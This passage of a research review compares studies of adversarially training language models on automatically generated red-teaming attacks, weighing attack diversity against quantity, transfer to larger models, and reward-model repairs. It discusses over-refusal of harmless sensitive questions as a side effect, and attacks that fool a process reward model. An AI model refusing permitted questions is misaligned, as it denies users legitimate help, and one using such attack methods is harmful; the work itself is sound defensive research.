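Training a model on prompts from any of the trained attackers protected it almost completely against that same attacker. A developer who trained on REINFORCE's prompts and tested with REINFORCE would report an attack success rate of zero, although more than half of the prompts from Active Attacks would still succeed. Training on prompts from Active Attacks, which covered the most categories of harm, protected best against the other methods. This result is the strongest evidence in these studies that training on varied attacks protects a model more widely.

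Yun and colleagues emphasise a result on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 31.28% of the new attacks got past the copy trained on the GFlowNet's attacks, but only 0.07% of the GFlowNet's attacks got past the copy trained on the new ones. They call this a gain of more than 400 times, but that ratio is very unstable because its denominator is so close to zero. The 31.28% also had a standard deviation of about 26 points across the three runs. Still, the average success rate of the new attacks against the GFlowNet-trained copy was between 24% and 31% on all four models, so the direction of the result seems reliable.

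The attackers in this comparison were also fairly similar. They all started from the same small language model and wrote prompts of at most 20 tokens, and the reinforcement-learning attackers all learned from the same classifier's scores. The table therefore includes nothing like a GCG suffix, a long conversation or an attack written by a person. Active Attacks begins as an ordinary GFlowNet search, so its training set probably includes many of the attacks that the older GFlowNet method finds.

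Yun and colleagues' checks may also have made the repairs look more complete than they were. They generated at most 30 tokens of each answer and judged the results with the same classifier that had guided the attackers. Geisler and colleagues found that models under attack sometimes refuse in their first sentences and then answer anyway, so a 30-token check could count such an answer as safe.

Yun and colleagues also did not run a new search against the final trained models. Such a search might find more weaknesses, because their method trains the target model repeatedly and relies on a fresh attacker finding new weaknesses each time. The variety of the attacks stopped growing after about five rounds, possibly because few weaknesses remained or because this attacker could not find the rest.

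### Reusing attacks on other models

A developer could save computing time by finding attacks on a small model and using them to train larger ones. Yun and colleagues tried this by training nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on prompts they had found by attacking Qwen2.5-1.5B. After training on prompts from Active Attacks, the nine models resisted between 97% and 99% of the test attacks. Llama-3.3-70B resisted 99%, compared with 71% after training on prompts from the older GFlowNet.

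The narrower training sets gave erratic results. Qwen2.5-14B had a resistance rate of 62% after training on the GFlowNet's prompts and 76% after training on imitations of published attacks. The standard deviations were 17 and 10 points, so this difference may be due to chance. Yun and colleagues do not give the larger models' resistance before training in this comparison, so we can't tell whether the GFlowNet's prompts helped.

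### More attacks or more kinds of attack?

A varied training set can also contain more working attacks than a repetitive one, and the larger number might explain its advantage. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on 1,000 working attacks of ten kinds and another on 100 attacks of one kind. If the first copy is safer, either the number of attacks or their variety could be the reason. To separate the two effects, the developer would also need a copy trained on 1,000 attacks of one kind and a copy trained on 100 attacks of ten kinds.

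Giving every method the same number of prompts doesn't solve the problem, because many of the prompts may not work. The success rates in Lee and colleagues' experiment imply that about 872 of the refitted GFlowNet's 1,024 prompts drew a harmful answer from the untrained model. The plain GFlowNet had about 118 working prompts, the imitator of published attacks about 40, and the novelty-seeking attacker none. The refitted GFlowNet's advantage over these three could therefore come from having more working prompts. Quantity cannot explain its advantage over REINFORCE, which had even more working prompts, about 1,008, but nearly all of them were the same.

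Yun and colleagues' comparison controls for this better. The four attackers trained by reinforcement learning each supplied between about 835 and 989 working prompts, averaged over the four models. Active Attacks supplied about 909, fewer than the GFlowNet's 989, and still gave much broader protection. The paper's evaluation section specifies 1,024 prompts for every method, but according to its description of Active Attacks, the final model trains on everything collected in all rounds. If so, it may have trained on more attacks than the others.

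Some of the protection also seems to come from practice at refusing, regardless of which prompts are used. Only about 16 of the 1,024 prompts imitating published attacks worked, but training on them lowered REINFORCE's success rate from 92% to 65%, though that of Active Attacks fell only from 89% to 77%. A developer who compares a trained model with an untrained one will therefore credit the attacks with some protection that comes from refusal practice in general.

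Samvelyan and colleagues did not compare their training set with a less varied one of the same size, so their results show that training on archived attacks helps but not that the variety helps. Turning off their similarity filter produced archives with more successful prompts but much more repetition, so they could have trained one copy of the model on 1,200 filtered prompts and another on 1,200 unfiltered ones. This would test the effect of varied wording fairly directly. Wang and colleagues achieved high coverage with Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming and suggest that developers could use its attacks for safety training, but they report no experiment testing whether this would protect a model.

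### A repair where variety made no difference

Shihab and Afrin ran the most careful control in August 2026, and it showed no benefit from variety. They trained the Qwen process reward model to stop rewarding the wrong solutions that their edits produced, by minimising this loss:

L = L_clean + (λ/n) Σ max(0, S(edited) − S(original) + m)

S is the model's score for a solution, and the sum runs over the n attacks in the training set. L_clean discourages changes to the scores of ordinary solutions, and λ controls the weight on the attacks and is set to 0.5. The margin m is 0.1, so an attack adds nothing to the sum once the edited, wrong version of a solution scores at least 0.1 less than the correct one. If the correct solution scores 0.60 and the wrong version scores 0.75, the attack adds 0.25.

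They split 107 problems into two groups and searched for attacks on 53 of them, which gave 20 successful edits for training. Before the repair, a search on the other 54 problems succeeded on 8. After the repair, a new search succeeded on 2 to 4, depending on the random settings. The largest increase in score fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst remaining attack was still more than half as severe as before.

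Shihab and Afrin then repeated the repair with three other training sets of the same size: randomly generated attacks, attacks from a systematic pass through the grid, and only the strongest attacks. With each set, the new search succeeded on 2 of the 54 problems. Training only on ordinary solutions changed nothing. They conclude that the improvement came from training on attacks, not from the diversity of the archive.

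This is good evidence that an archive isn't always a better source of training data, but variety had little chance to help here. All 20 attacks found for the repair worked by adding useless checking steps, so the archive could vary only the details of the attacks, not the kind of weakness they exploited. Active Attacks, by contrast, found prompts in several categories of harm, so its training set could cover weaknesses that a narrower set left out. The two results are compatible if variety helps only when it adds different weaknesses.

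Shihab and Afrin also tried differently worded attacks that were not used in training. But these worked on only about 4% of problems even before the repair, too few to show whether the protection carried over.

### Fixing a familiar target first

These experiments compare varied prompts with repetitive ones. They don't compare attacks from single-target and set-valued searches, because their attackers all aimed at a range of failures. The evidence on narrow targets comes from attacks on already trained models.

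Geisler and colleagues expect developers to remove failures near the standard affirmative prefix first, because many attacks aim at it. A model could then resist those attacks while still giving harmful answers that begin differently. The risk is greatest when a developer uses the same target to find failures, train the model and check the result.

Zhu and colleagues' results fit this prediction, because GCG succeeded far more often on Llama-3 with an opening chosen for that model than with the standard prefix. They concluded that resistance to familiar openings had not extended to unfamiliar ones. The gap between the two expected-score results and the two fixed-target results against circuit breakers also fits the prediction.

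These results show that a model can look much safer when attacks are optimized for one target than for another, but they don't show that training on narrow-target attacks caused the gap. Llama-3 rarely begins any answer with the first word of the standard prefix, so its style may explain part of the difference. To test this, a developer could run GCG twice on the same requests, once optimizing for an affirmative prefix and once for the expected judge score, then train a separate copy of the model on the successful attacks from each run, using the same number for each copy. If Geisler and colleagues are right, the copy trained on the prefix attacks should remain more vulnerable to new searches that accept any harmful answer. Attacking both copies with a third method, such as PAIR, would test whether the protection from either kind of training extends beyond GCG.

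### What the model loses

Training a model on attacks can also make it less useful. After Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 this way, its score fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 41.2% to 40.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A reward model's rating of its helpfulness fell from 0.518 to 0.513. The researchers attribute the drop in helpfulness to training only on attacks, and think adding ordinary requests would probably prevent it.

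Yun and colleagues found even less damage. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved slightly on five of six general benchmarks and lost about half a point on the sixth. But these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and a model can keep its scores on them while more often refusing harmless requests that resemble attacks.

Active Attacks gives a specific reason to worry about this. Its example attacks include the question about tetanus, as well as requests for the laws against assault in Spain, a US senator's phone number and a way to keep other people off one's own network. Training a model to refuse prompts like these would teach it to refuse ordinary questions. The near-zero success rates in the cross-attack table could therefore reflect broad protection, some over-refusal or both. The benchmark scores show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but not how it treats harmless questions about sensitive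 subjects.

Repeated rounds of training could make the problem worse. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. When half of the answers are harmful, about 5% of the new training examples are mistakes. If training lowers the share of harmful answers to 1%, the judge flags 9 harmful answers and about 50 harmless ones in every 1,000, so about 85% of the next round's examples are mistakes. A search that rewards high scores from the judge may also favor harmless answers the judge wrongly flags once real failures become hard to find.

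Shihab and Afrin's repair had a different drawback, which would not have been visible from a single measure. The reward model ranked correct solutions above wrong ones more often, with the probability rising from 0.884 to at least 0.915. But its scores became less accurate as probabilities, with squared error rising from 0.342 to as much as 0.385, because it gave higher scores to both correct and wrong solutions. A developer who only picks the highest-scoring solution might not notice, but one who accepts every solution above a fixed score could accept more wrong answers.

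For a language model, the equivalent check is to write harmless requests that closely resemble the attacks and compare how often the model refuses them before and after training. A person should also review a sample of the training prompts, particularly in later rounds, and remove those for which a helpful answer would do no harm.
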